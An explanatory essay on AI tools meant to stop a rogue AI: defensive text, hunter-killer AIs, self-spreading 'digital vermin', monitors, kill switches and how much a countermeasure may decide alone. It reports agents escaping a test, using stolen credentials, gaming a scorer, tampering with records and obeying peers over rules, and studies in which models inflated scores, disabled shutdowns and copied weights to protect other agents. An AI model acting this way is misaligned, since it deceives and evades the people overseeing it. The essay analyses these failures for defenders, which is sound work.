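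Defensive text therefore works only if the model acts on it, like a stop message typed to an agent, even though it comes from outside. The agents in these tests were also doing harm because a user had told them to. A misaligned system with a strong goal of its own is probably closer to the agents told to ignore stop messages, so the lower figures seem the better guide to how it would respond.

Real success rates would be lower still, because Lee and colleagues made sure every agent reached the text. If an agent opens the right page in 60% of attacks, a text that stops 47% of the agents that read it will stop about 28% of the attacks. They also ran each combination of agent, model and text only once to limit costs, so small differences between the texts may be due to chance.

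The effect on harmless agents is a bigger obstacle to using such text on an ordinary website. Suppose 10,000 agents running on GPT-5.2 visit an online shop and ten of them are malicious. The automatically chosen text would stop about five of the malicious agents, but it would also reduce the number of harmless agents that finish their task from about 7,860 to 2,200. The shop would lose more than 1,100 legitimate tasks for each malicious agent stopped. Lee and colleagues suggest placing the text only where harm is most likely, such as on payment pages and bulk downloads.

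A decoy like those in Mantis avoids most of this problem, because no legitimate agent has a reason to visit one. This makes defensive text more promising inside a company's own network than on its public website. An order to stop has little downside there, so it is worth including even if it works on only one intruder in ten.

### Hunter-killer AI

Monitors, analysts and defensive text are used only on machines whose owners have agreed to them. Vermeer considers two kinds of AI that would enter other people's machines to fight a rogue AI that has already spread around the world. He considers only narrow tools, meaning models that can do one kind of job, with their agency (the ability to act independently in pursuit of a goal) removed or restricted.

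The hunter-killer AI would presumably start on machines its builders control and search for computers running the rogue AI. It would break into them, delete the rogue AI, and move on from there to others. In the freight company's case, it could have deleted the rogue AI from all fifteen hacked servers without anyone having to phone the universities and small firms that owned them.

Vermeer says a hunter-killer AI would need the skill to break into unfamiliar machines and keep running there. It would also have to beat an opponent that adapts and has a lot of computing power, while staying under human control or sharing human aims. He isn't worried about the break-in skills, because a rogue AI that had spread so far would presumably have them already, which would show that people can build a system with those skills. But he suspects that nobody could build a hunter-killer that is both capable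 enough to win and reliably under control. If its builders restrict its agency, as his definition requires, it may lose to an unrestricted opponent.

A hunter-killer AI might have much more computing power than its target, because a government could give it entire data centres, while a rogue AI running on stolen machines has to compete for computing power. Vermeer thinks this might make up for the restrictions, if more computing power does make an AI more capable. The extra chips would help the hunter-killer plan and look for weaknesses, but the rogue AI could repair the weaknesses in the machines it holds, and the hunter-killer would still have to find a way into each of them.

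No such system is known to exist, and the idea is speculative. The closest experiments are probably Palisade's self-replication tests, but nothing on the servers resisted the AI.

A milder version of the removal tool would work only on machines that cloud companies and other owners let it access. It would be easier to build because it would need no hacking skills and would not have to copy itself. It could run from one place, so its operator could stop it by ending a single program. It would not reach machines whose owners refused or didn't know they had a problem, but a rogue AI that needs powerful chips may have most of its copies in data centres whose owners are easy to contact.

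### Digital vermin

Digital vermin would be self-copying programs that spread to as many computers as possible and keep the processors busy with useless calculations, leaving less computing power for the rogue AI. They would not look for the rogue AI itself. Vermeer credits the idea to Edward Geist, a colleague at RAND, and compares it to releasing a pest into an ecosystem that another invader is taking over. Digital vermin would work much like the programs criminals already spread to secretly produce cryptocurrency on other people's computers, but on a massive scale.

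Programs that spread between machines to counter a rogue AI would need to be able to break into those machines and keep running there. They would also have to change their own code as they spread, or the rogue AI could learn to recognise and delete them. This self-modification is hard to reconcile with Vermeer's requirement that the tool be narrow and have little agency, since a program that keeps rewriting itself may not stay narrow.

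Vermeer says the vermin would ideally have a kill switch so that people could remove them after the crisis, but he calls this optional. The rogue AI might find the switch and use it, and people facing a catastrophe might care more about hindering the AI than about cleaning up afterwards.

The vermin could help without occupying every machine. Suppose each copy of the rogue AI makes 0.5 new copies a day and responders remove copies at a rate of 0.4 a day, so the number of copies is growing. If vermin completely occupy a share *v* of the machines the AI could use, and the AI can't push them out, its copying rate falls to

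0.5 × (1 − *v*).

This drops below 0.4 when *v* is more than 20%, so vermin on just over a fifth of the suitable machines would turn growth into decline. The owners of those machines would also lose the use of them, which for AI chips could mean closing a fifth of the services that depend on the chips. If the AI can remove the vermin from half the machines they occupy, the vermin would have to spread to more than 40% of the suitable machines to have the same effect.

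Digital vermin are even more speculative than hunter-killers. Vermeer says the concept is too undeveloped to determine most of its technical requirements. He suggests that a government using either kind of AI tool could release it before shutting down the internet. This order makes sense because the tools would need the network to reach the rogue AI's machines.

### Earlier programs that hunted other programs

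The idea of releasing one program to remove another is more than fifty years old. In 1971, Bob Thomas of the American company BBN wrote an experimental program called Creeper. It moved between large computers on the ARPANET, the research network that preceded the internet, and displayed a message inviting people to catch it. His colleague Ray Tomlinson wrote a version that copied itself, and then wrote Reaper, which travelled the same network and deleted Creeper.

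Reaper's task was easy because Creeper did not hide, change or resist removal, the network was small, and the programs' developers worked for the same company.

A more realistic test came in August 2003, when a worm called Blaster infected Windows machines around the world. A worm is a program that spreads between computers by itself, and Blaster did so through a flaw that Microsoft had published a fix for the month before. A week later, someone released a second worm, Welchia, which entered computers through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, tried to download and install Microsoft's fix, and restarted the machine.

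Welchia removed Blaster from computers, but it also overloaded networks. Before trying to enter a computer, it sent a short signal to check whether anything was there, and so many infected machines were sending these signals that networks couldn't handle the traffic. This disrupted Air Canada's check-in desks and the internal network of the US Navy and Marine Corps. Each organisation then had to clean Welchia off its computers, as it would have had to do with Blaster.

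### Bontchev's case against "good" viruses

Vesselin Bontchev, a Bulgarian antivirus researcher, collected the objections to helpful viruses in a 1994 paper. The first technical objection was that once a virus is loose, its author can't control where it goes, call it back, or correct every copy if it has a bug. Welchia's author programmed it to delete itself in 2004, which limited how long it could do damage but didn't prevent the harm to Air Canada in August 2003. This objection applies even more to AI tools, because their developers can't fully predict how the tools will behave, and digital vermin that rewrite themselves might lose their expiry date in the process.

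Bontchev also objected that security software and its users can't easily tell a good virus from a bad one. Digital signatures, which prove who issued a program, now largely solve this problem. A government could sign its hunter-killer and ask owners to let it run. But the signing key would be an obvious target for a rogue AI that is good at stealing credentials, and many owners would hesitate to let a foreign government's program run on their computers.

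His complaint that viruses waste memory and disk space had become much weaker, since a small program makes no noticeable difference to a modern computer. It applies again to AI, because a hunter-killer that carried its own model might need 100 gigabytes and a powerful chip on every machine it spread to. Digital vermin would waste resources by design.

The legal objection still holds, because a virus changes other people's computers without their permission, which is a crime in many countries even if the change is an improvement. A court can authorise such changes, as with the FBI's removal of PlugX, but only within its own country. Bontchev also warned that people with bad intentions could adapt a helpful virus. A hunter-killer would give them more abilities to adapt, and it would have to carry those abilities onto machines that the rogue AI already controls.

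Perhaps his most important objection is that anything useful a virus can do, an ordinary program can do without spreading by itself. This is clearly true of installing security updates, as Welchia did. Windows now installs most of them automatically from a known source, and the owner can usually postpone or undo them.

The same objection rules out self-spreading AI tools in most situations, but it is weakest in the one Vermeer considers, where a rogue AI holds machines all over the world and locks out their owners, so nobody can install an ordinary removal program. Responders don't need a self-spreading tool if owners can still let them in. Bontchev himself listed conditions that a beneficial self-copying program would have to meet and sketched a program that might meet them. A tool that breaks into machines would fail any condition that requires the owner's consent, so a government that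 released one would be relying on the emergency to justify it.

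## How a countermeasure AI can fail or become a second problem

Even an emergency does not justify releasing one AI against another if the released AI is likely to make matters worse. The argument that it might make them worse has three steps.

1. To defeat a capable AI, a tool must be about as capable and as free to act.
2. Nobody knows how to build a system that capable and free and be sure that it is aligned.
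3. Releasing the tool may therefore add a danger as large as the first.

This is why Vermeer doubts that a hunter-killer AI could both win and stay under control. He thinks a "guardrail AI", a second system that keeps the first within limits, might restrict the hunter-killer so much that it loses.

Most responses to a misaligned AI are not the fight on equal terms that the first step describes. A bank can freeze a fraudster's account without being as clever as the fraudster, and it can cancel an AI agent's credential just as easily. Defenders usually own the machines, issue the credentials and can call the police. They may also need only narrow skills, since noticing that a server is sending 100 gigabytes to an unknown recipient is much easier than planning a break-in. These advantages shrink as the AI spreads to other people's machines. In Vermeer's scenario, where the AI holds machines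 all over the world and locks out their owners, the first step is close to true.

The second step is true of every current model, but it leaves open how likely the tool is to misbehave in this job. Its builders can reduce the risk by rehearsing one kind of task thousands of times and running the tool for only minutes at a stretch. But responders will want the best model they can get, which may be the one that caused the trouble. In the investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion, GPT-5.6 Sol analysed the transcripts, and it was also one of the two models whose agents had carried out the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying but say they cannot rule it out, and they worried that reading about agents colluding might make it more inclined to collude.

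Whether the added danger matters depends on the size of the first one. Let *r* be the chance of disaster without the tool and *s* the share of that risk the tool removes. If the two risks are independent and the disasters equally bad, using the tool helps as long as its own chance of causing a disaster is below

*rs* / (1 − *r*(1 − *s*)).

If the AI has a 20% chance of causing a disaster and the tool would halve it, the tool is worth using only if its own chance of causing a disaster is below about 11%. If the AI's chance is only 2%, that limit falls to about 1%. A tool with a 5% chance of causing a disaster is therefore worth using in the first case but not in the second.

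The dilemma applies almost fully to a hunter-killer but barely to a monitor that can only pause agents, because such a monitor could hardly cause a disaster of that size. Most tools that people might build fall between these two, and they can fail in several ways that call for different remedies.

### Wrong target

If a rogue AI runs on a freely downloadable model, its copies have the same weights as the legitimate ones. A tool that searches for the model's file will also find legitimate copies at hospitals and universities. A rogue copy differs in its instructions, the account that started it and what it does. The July intrusion posed this problem on a small scale, because some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol while OpenAI's customers were using the same model.

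Suppose 200,000 machines run a model and 1,000 of them host rogue copies. A tool classifies each machine by its behaviour, is right 99% of the time, and deletes the copies it classifies as rogue. It will delete 990 rogue copies and 1,990 legitimate ones, so about two out of three deletions will be mistakes.

One remedy is for operators to register each copy when they start it and give it a digital certificate that the tool can check. The July agents devised a similar scheme themselves. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an unintended action, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically. By the end of that day, at least 19 had published keys and they had sent 429 signed messages. The scheme had two weaknesses that an operator should avoid. Nothing proved who had published a key, and at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed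 message without checking the signature.

A certificate shows only that someone registered the copy. A misaligned agent started by its own operator will have a valid certificate, so the tool should still watch what certified copies do. It should pause suspicious copies instead of deleting them, so that people can undo its mistakes.

### Wrong means

An order to "make it stop" puts no limit on the methods used. The freight company's tool might stop the copy on the supplier's computer by ending one program, but it might also do so by wiping the disk, locking the supplier's staff out of their accounts or flooding the supplier's network with traffic. Listing the allowed methods and forbidding everything else is safer than listing prohibitions, which cover only the methods somebody thought of in advance.

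But an AI may not follow a written list. The July agents were told to break into one target program through one particular weakness, and they discussed this restriction at length while getting around it. One of them noted that attacking outside infrastructure was not part of the task, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken in the required way, which helps explain the cheating. Countermeasure tools will also face impossible tasks, for example when the last copy of the misaligned AI is on a machine they have no right to enter.

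The list therefore has to consist of permissions that something outside the tool enforces. If the tool's only credential lets it pause programs, it can't use that credential to wipe a disk, even if it concludes that it needs to.

The tool also needs an acceptable way to give up. Of the roughly 1,200 agents in July, only three to six considered alerting a person, and none did. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that agents sometimes asked one another, rather than a person, what was allowed. Some of those that considered alerting a person saw no way to reach one, which a simple "call a person" command would fix. One that had found exposed credentials thought reporting them wasn't its task, so the instructions should also say that reporting a failure counts as finishing the job.

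### Capture

A rogue AI can take over a tool by breaking into the machine that runs the tool, which gives the AI all the tool's permissions. It may also be able to persuade the tool to cooperate, because a tool that investigates an AI has to read what that AI writes.

The July agents are the best evidence of how strongly one agent's message can affect another. Some of their joint experiments needed a volunteer to gather information for the rest, though it would probably fail its own test. One agent, which still had a very large computing budget, objected that it would be giving up its own chance. Others wrote "GO" and told it to sacrifice itself immediately, and it concluded, "Sacrifice rational." Another agent had promised to volunteer but then tried to put it off for two hours. A third agent urged it to keep its word because the result would "save hundreds", and it decided to go ahead.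 Wijk and colleagues did not establish how either experiment ended.

Both agents were worried about their results, not about doing wrong, so these cases do not show that "GO" can overcome a moral objection. The agent that continued because its peers were doing it comes closer to showing that. A few agents held back. One decided that another agent's activity on Hugging Face was malicious and stayed out of it. A different agent would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risks, but it kept using stolen credentials.

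Peer pressure could also prevent harm. One agent found that it could send email from a hacked machine and asked the others whether it could email a researcher to request access to a dataset. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering (tricking a person into giving access), and the first agent obeyed. It would probably also have obeyed a "GO". The agents treated the message board as an authority, and a countermeasure AI with the same habit would be dependable only if nobody hostile could post to the board.

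The habit may come from training. A researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. OpenAI says it lets agents delegate work to one another in a fraction of its training and evaluation runs. The developer of a countermeasure AI could leave out such training, but the AI might then be worse at dividing a large search among its copies.

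A countermeasure AI can also adopt its target's point of view when nobody is trying to persuade it. Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often did this uncritically with the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, and had given the change a harmless-looking description. The AI analyst did not make this deception clear. A second AI analyst reviewing the case thought the first might have overstated the concern, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

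Small chances of persuasion add up over a long investigation. If each message has an independent 0.1% chance of persuading the tool, a tool that reads 1,000 messages has a 63% chance of being persuaded. One precaution is to start a fresh copy every few messages, so that a persuaded copy affects only a few decisions. It also helps to let the copy that reads the target's text return only "pause", "release" or "ask a person", and have another program carry out the answer. Orders should reach the tool through a channel that the target can't write to.

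A countermeasure AI could also be fooled by faked evidence. At least 20% of the agents in the July transcripts showed clear interest in tampering with their own records, mainly to fool the test's automatic scorer rather than people. That is reassuring for human investigators but less so for a countermeasure AI, which is also an automatic checker. It should compare an agent's transcript with records made elsewhere, such as the network log.

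### Reluctance to stop another AI

A countermeasure AI might fail because it protects its target. Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, tested eight models, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on office tasks that would lead to another AI agent being shut down or deleted. In one task, the model scored the other agent's work, and a low score meant the company would retire the agent. In another, it had to clear files off a server that held the other agent's weights. Nobody told the model to protect the agent. It learned from company files or its stored memory how well the two had worked together.

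All eight models sometimes acted to save the other agent. They inflated its score, disabled the shutdown, copied its weights to another server, or followed the rules only when they expected someone to be watching. They did so even for agents described as uncooperative, and more often for friendly ones, at rates of up to 99%.

*Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, found the same pattern but could not confirm how large the effect is. Its results for GPT 5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter and colleagues reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same settings and also got results that differed from the originals, perhaps because Google had changed the model. A measured rate may therefore no longer be accurate by the time a company uses the model.

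The replication also replaced the other agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The models protected the person about as much as the AI, which suggests a broad reluctance to harm a colleague rather than a special loyalty among AI systems. Duke University's *I'm sorry HAL, I can't say that* (2026) mentions two possible sources of this behaviour. Models may have learned it from human writing about loyalty in the training data, or they may apply their safety training against causing harm too widely. Confusion seems unlikely, at least for Kimi K2.5, because in 99% of the transcripts in which it misbehaved, it acknowledged in its written reasoning that its choice conflicted with its instructions and justified that choice.

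Critics suspect that the experimental setup produced the behaviour. According to AnIntent's *Why AI Peer-Preservation Is the Alignment Problem Companies Are Not Ready For*, some think the models may have recognised they were in a simulation. Yujin Potter replied that her team had never claimed the models have a "genuine peer-preservation motivation". Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) cites Google DeepMind research suggesting that earlier reports of models resisting their own shutdown were largely due to the wording of the prompts. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation study, told Fortune that its prompts did not mention protecting the other agent. But a file describing a friendly history can also steer a model, so her reply answers only part of the criticism.

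A more important limit is that the agents in these tests had done poor work or were on a server that was about to close, but were not attacking anyone. A model may be much more willing to stop an AI that is attacking someone. Still, even rare reluctance would be a serious problem, because a few copies left running can soon multiply back to the original number.

An operator can test for this by giving the tool realistic shutdown tasks before an emergency, including some where the target is a copy of the same model. The operator can also avoid telling the tool about any history it has with the target, and have an ordinary program carry out the deletion. Some models, especially Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, sometimes openly refused the task on the grounds that the shutdown was unethical. An open refusal is much less dangerous than a false report of success, because the operator knows to use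 something else.

### Outliving the emergency

A tool that copies itself may keep running after the rogue AI is gone. Edward Geist originally imagined digital vermin as programs that "went feral" and escaped from a simulation into real computers. A kill switch might help stop the tool afterwards, but the rogue AI could trigger it first.

An expiry date is unreliable in a program that rewrites itself, because any copy that loses the date survives and can multiply. Suppose there are a million copies of the vermin, and rewriting has accidentally disabled the expiry date in one of them. On the chosen day, the other 999,999 delete themselves. If the last one doubles daily, there will be about a million again after 20 days, and none of them will expire.

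Tools that never copy themselves can also leave things behind. Stopping one of the July agents did not undo what it had built or passed on. Some of the agents set up small programs that sent information to the message board after the agents' own runs had ended. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a new agent with a larger budget, which then directed much of the work. After 13 July, a later group of agents found the board and took over the signing scheme.

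A countermeasure AI will leave accounts, scheduled jobs and special permissions that an attacker could use on the machines it defends. Responders should set the tool's credentials to expire, keep a list of everything it installs, and have people who did not run the tool check that list afterwards.

### Shared blind spots

Two monitors can miss the same attacks, just as they can raise the same false alarms. Suppose each monitor misses 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, both miss only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Now suppose that half of each monitor's misses have a common cause, such as a kind of attack that was absent from the training data of both. Those attacks, 5% of the total, get past both monitors. Each monitor also misses another 5% for reasons of its own. The share that gets past both is then about

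0.05 + 0.05² = 0.0525,

or roughly 5%. Out of 1,000 attacks, 52 or 53 would get through instead of ten. A third monitor of the same kind would reduce this only to about 50, whereas a third independent one would have reduced the ten to one.

It is easy to overlook flaws that could make two monitors fail together. Both may run on the same model, read the same incomplete log or rely on the same definition of an attack. The peer-preservation research has this weakness too, because the original study and the replication both used GPT-4.1-mini to score some transcripts. If GPT-4.1-mini misjudges a certain kind of answer, the replication will repeat the error and appear to confirm the mistaken result. The researchers who ran the replication did check 50 of the replication's scores by hand.

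The calculation assumes that 5% of attacks happen to exploit the common weakness, but an attacking AI that discovers the weakness could exploit it every time.

Operators can plant test attacks to measure how much two monitors' misses overlap. If each monitor misses 40 of 400 attacks and their misses are independent, about four attacks should get past both. If 21 get past both, about half of each monitor's misses have a common cause. Operators can reduce the overlap by combining checks that work differently, such as an AI model that reads transcripts, a fixed limit on network traffic and a person who reads a random sample. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists a similar lesson, that security controls must be robust and independent of one another.

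### Why no program can recognise every harmful program

Better monitors can reduce misses, but no monitor can be perfect for all programs. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) applies a classic result of computer science to this question.

Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will finish or run for ever. If such a checker existed, one could write another program, called Contrary, which takes the text of any program and uses the checker to predict whether that program would finish if given its own text as input. Contrary then runs for ever if the prediction is yes, and finishes at once if it is no. When Contrary is given its own text, it does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker is wrong and cannot exist.

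No program can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will do harm. For any program *T* and input *I*, someone could write a new program that runs *T* on *I* in a sealed simulation and then, if *T* finishes, does something harmful. The new program does harm exactly when *T* finishes, so a program that could always predict harm could also tell whether any program finishes on any input, which Turing proved impossible. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that strict containment is infeasible for a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any human, because it could run any program a computer can run, on input as complex as the state of the world.

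The proof shows that every checker fails on some program, but a checker may still work on the particular program it is given. Fred Cohen proved a similar result about computer viruses in the 1980s, and antivirus software has been useful anyway. The proof also assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. In principle, one could predict a real machine's behavior by checking all its possible states, but a memory of only 300 bits has about 10⁹⁰ of them, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

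A tool does not have to sort every program correctly. It can allow only the programs it can show to be safe and stop all the others. The proof does not rule out such a tool. If its reasoning is sound, it never lets a harmful program through. But it also stops harmless programs that it cannot show to be safe.

Nobody can currently prove that an AI model with billions of parameters will behave well, so a tool that demanded such a proof would stop every such model. But people can often prove something about the limits around a model. The wholesaler can't show that its payment agent is honest, but if the bank refuses any payment above $5,000 and accepts at most 50 an hour, the wholesaler can show that the agent will lose it no more than $250,000 in an hour through that account. The reply therefore supports strict permissions more than it supports cleverer monitors.

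### Who stops the stopper

If it takes a countermeasure AI to stop a misaligned AI, it may take a third AI to stop the countermeasure AI, and so on without end. Having two AIs watch each other would not solve this, because they might miss the same problems or protect each other.

The chain of guards can end if each guard has a simpler job than the system it guards. The countermeasure AI has to find rogue copies among thousands of legitimate ones, which takes judgement. Its guard only has to check each action against a list of allowed actions, which a short program can do without a language model. Engineers can read all of that program's code and test it thoroughly. As a further backup, a timer can cut the countermeasure AI's power unless someone renews its permission. The timer can break, but it has no goals and nobody can persuade it to leave the power on.

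People still have to write the list and renew the permission, and they can be mistaken, dishonest or deceived. This problem is much older than AI, and companies and governments handle it imperfectly by dividing authority between people who answer to different bosses and having auditors and courts review their decisions afterwards.

This solution works only if the guard and the timer are outside the tool. The operator can do this for a tool on its own machines or in a cooperating company's data centre. A hunter-killer AI or digital vermin on strangers' computers would carry its limits in its own code, where a mistake, a rewrite or the rogue AI could remove them. The last safeguard would then be the owners of those computers, who may not know the tool is there.

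## How much a countermeasure AI should decide alone

An operator that can reach its countermeasure AI still has to choose how much the tool may do before a person gets involved. It can give the tool one of four levels of authority:

1. The tool advises, and people decide and act.
2. The tool prepares an action but carries it out only after a person approves.
3. The tool acts at once, and a person can reverse the action afterwards.
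4. The tool acts where no person can reach it in time.

The AI that Hugging Face used in July 2026 only advised. It listed the stolen credentials, and staff replaced them. A hunter-killer AI on strangers' computers, by contrast, would act where no one could intervene.

A tool can have more authority in practice than its rules give it. If a reviewer approves 1,000 requests a day at ten seconds each, the review adds a delay but hardly any judgement. An operator can test the review by inserting requests that a careful reviewer would refuse and counting how many the reviewer approves.

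Stopping a system involves deciding whether it is dangerous, whether to stop it, and how. A countermeasure AI can have different authority over each decision. Suppose the French hospital group uses one to watch its scheduling agent. The countermeasure AI can judge by itself whether the agent is dangerous, because it can compare every cancelled operation with the patient's record within seconds, and a wrong judgement does no harm until someone acts on it.

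Whether to stop the agent depends on things the duty manager knows better than the tool, such as whether enough staff are in the building to schedule by hand. The hospital might let the tool stop the agent at night, when a few hours without scheduling hardly matter, but require the manager's approval during the day. People should decide in advance how the tool may stop the agent. For example, it may take away the agent's permission to change the operating list, but it may not shut down the server, which also holds patient records.

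### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

After the July intrusion, OpenAI left the decision to stop with people but limited the time they have to make it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes small detectors that read a model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass anything suspicious to AI investigators. The investigators examine the model's reasoning and tool use. If they find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who must pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

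This requires whoever wants to continue to justify it. But OpenAI also allows up to 30 minutes between the first sign of trouble and the alert, so an agent could run for an hour without anyone breaking the rule. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models.

The rule depends on somebody responding to the alert. In August, OpenAI was working on software that would end a test automatically if nobody responded within a short time. The company's long-term goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems.

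The arrangement worked badly on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got onto the internet. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent first reached an outside chatbot, and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. Under the 30-minute rule, a severe alert would have required a pause by about 42 minutes after that first contact. OpenAI expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. An unreliable automatic stop can be worse than none if people wait for it instead of acting, though it is unclear whether that happened here.

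The UK AI Security Institute was faster in a similar case. OpenAI says the institute was testing one of its models when security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July. The institute stopped the related tests, isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour.

### Control Room

On 9 November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a system for stopping research jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works. Each job receives an identification number. When a job requests output from a model, the inference engine (the software that runs the model) checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. Once Control Room has recorded the job as terminated, the engine refuses further requests. Stopping a job can take up to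 35 seconds because the engines briefly store permissions so that Control Room doesn't have to check every request afresh.

The monitor can send the stop instruction itself, so OpenAI has begun to let AI act before a person does, at least for some alarms. The monitor can decide whether to stop a job but not how, because Control Room can only cut off the model output the job receives. A mistake therefore does fairly little harm. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, the job's own program may continue to run, but without a model to make its decisions.

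If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the engines refuse all requests until it works again. The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* says this already applied to research on the most advanced models and would soon extend to the rest. OpenAI also checks continually for models running outside the system. Control Room does not cover OpenAI's public services, which have their own means of taking a model offline.

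CIOL notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results and no figures on how often Control Room has stopped a job or how many of those stops were mistakes. The 35 seconds also start only when the instruction arrives. In September, the problem was the two and a half hours that passed before the run ended, and a fast switch would have helped only if someone or something had used it sooner.

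Sometimes an early alarm gives people enough time to act themselves. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the July activity through its new monitors, they raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. Even a slow human review would have finished before the break-in. Automatic shutdown would have mattered more on 19 July, when agents did serious damage while staff were still responding to an alert.

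### Monitors that act first for customers

Some of OpenAI's customers already have a monitor that acts without asking them. OpenAI's developer guide *Misalignment monitoring* says the monitor reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop the conversation automatically. With some ways of connecting the customer's software to the model, the monitor only sends alerts, and with one it doesn't run at all.

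The monitor runs slightly behind the agent, so the agent may complete an action before the monitor stops it. According to the guide, the monitor can also flag legitimate activity, yet customers have no general way to resume a stopped conversation. They can presumably start a new one, but they lose the work in progress, so a false stop is only partly reversible.

According to Axios, Anthropic has focused more on testing whether its monitors notice sabotage than on automatic shutdown. Its system can hold back a risky action and alert a person. METR spent three weeks attacking that system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, and Anthropic had fixed some of them by September. Such weaknesses matter more as a monitor gains authority. A person may notice when a monitor's advice is wrong, but an automatic stop goes ahead on a false alarm and doesn't happen if the monitor misses an attack.

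### The price of waiting

Suppose there is a 20% chance that an alarm is real, a real incident causes $1 million of damage a minute, and a review takes 30 minutes. Waiting for the review costs

0.2 × 30 × $1 million = $6 million

on average. An automatic stop avoids that loss, but in the other 80% of cases it interrupts a harmless system. If a false stop costs *F*, the average cost of false stops is 0.8 × *F*. The automatic stop is better when this is less than $6 million, which means that *F* has to be below $7.5 million.

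With other figures, let *p* be the chance that the alarm is real, *D* the damage per minute and *t* the length of the review in minutes. The automatic stop is better when

*F* < *pDt* / (1 − *p*).

This applies the general rule for acting under uncertainty to the choice between stopping a system now and stopping it after a review. It assumes that the system does damage at a steady rate, that stopping it ends all the damage, and that the reviewers are always right. It leaves out the losses from stopping a system that really is dangerous, because the operator bears them whether the stop comes now or after the review.

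The limit changes a lot with the circumstances. If reviewers need only five minutes, the limit falls from $7.5 million to $1.25 million, so hiring more reviewers can be an alternative to automation. If only 1% of alarms are real, it falls to about $300,000. If the damage starts at $1 million a minute but doubles every ten minutes, a 30-minute wait allows about $101 million of damage instead of $30 million, and the limit rises to about $25 million.

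An operator can estimate *p* by letting the tool only advise at first and recording how often its alarms are real. Suppose 20 of its first 100 alarms are real. Then *p* is probably between 13% and 29%, which puts the limit between about $4.5 million and $12 million. If a false stop costs $1 million, the operator can automate the stop without knowing *p* more precisely. If it costs $8 million, the operator should keep the review and collect more data. The estimate stops being valid if an attacker learns to set off false alarms.

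### Why pauses can be automatic before deletions

The cost of a false stop depends mostly on how easily people can undo it. Suppose a service loses $100,000 for every minute it is down. If the tool pauses the service and reviewers release it after 30 minutes, a false alarm costs $3 million, well below the $7.5 million limit. Deleting the service would raise that cost to $288 million if staff needed two days to rebuild it. Suppose also that a real threat does $1 million of damage a minute during a 30-minute review. Automatic deletion would then make sense only if the alarm were more than about 91% likely to be real.

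Once the agent is paused, staff can take a day to decide whether to delete it and lose only a day of service. A tool that can pause an agent therefore has little need for authority to delete it. This argument fails if the agent can end the pause or has copies elsewhere that continue the damage.

A pause can have irreversible effects even if the software can resume. For example, a patient who misses an urgent operation may die before the scheduling agent is running again. The people who set a tool's authority should therefore consider the effects of a mistaken pause outside the computer.

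### Trading halts

Stock exchanges have used automatic, reversible trading halts for decades. American exchanges halt all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7% below its previous close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. At 20% they close for the day. The 7% rule halted trading four times in March 2020, and trading resumed after 15 minutes each time. The halt takes effect without anyone having to judge why prices are falling, and people can use the pause to work that out.

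A badly chosen threshold can cause the panic it is meant to stop. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused stock trading for 15 minutes if its main index fell 5% and ended trading for the day if it fell 7%. On 7 January the index hit both limits, and the market closed within half an hour of opening. A common explanation is that investors who saw the first halt rushed to sell before the second one could prevent them from selling. The authorities suspended the rule after four trading days.

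A misaligned AI that knows the threshold could also keep its activity just below it. A halt that ends automatically would not stop an AI that can wait until it is over.

### The CrowdStrike update

A faulty update caused the worst recent failure of automatic protection, without any attack or any AI pursuing its own goals. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent the update to Falcon, its security program that watches computers for intruders and can block them, and it made Windows machines crash. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had already crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments.

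To repair a machine, staff only had to delete one file. But an action is reversible in practice only if the means of reversing it still works afterwards, and many of the machines crashed again each time they started, before they could receive a correction over the network. Somebody had to repair those by hand. At 15 minutes each, repairing all 8.5 million machines would take about 2.1 million hours, or a year's work for more than 1,000 people.

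Falcon could do so much damage because it had deep access to every machine it protected and CrowdStrike sent the update to all of them at once. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the affected machines and waited an hour, it would have crashed about 85,000. The rest would have gone without the update for an hour, which can do harm during an attack, but usually not much. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases, and a countermeasure AI that acts on many machines should also act in stages.

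### The Patriot friendly-fire cases

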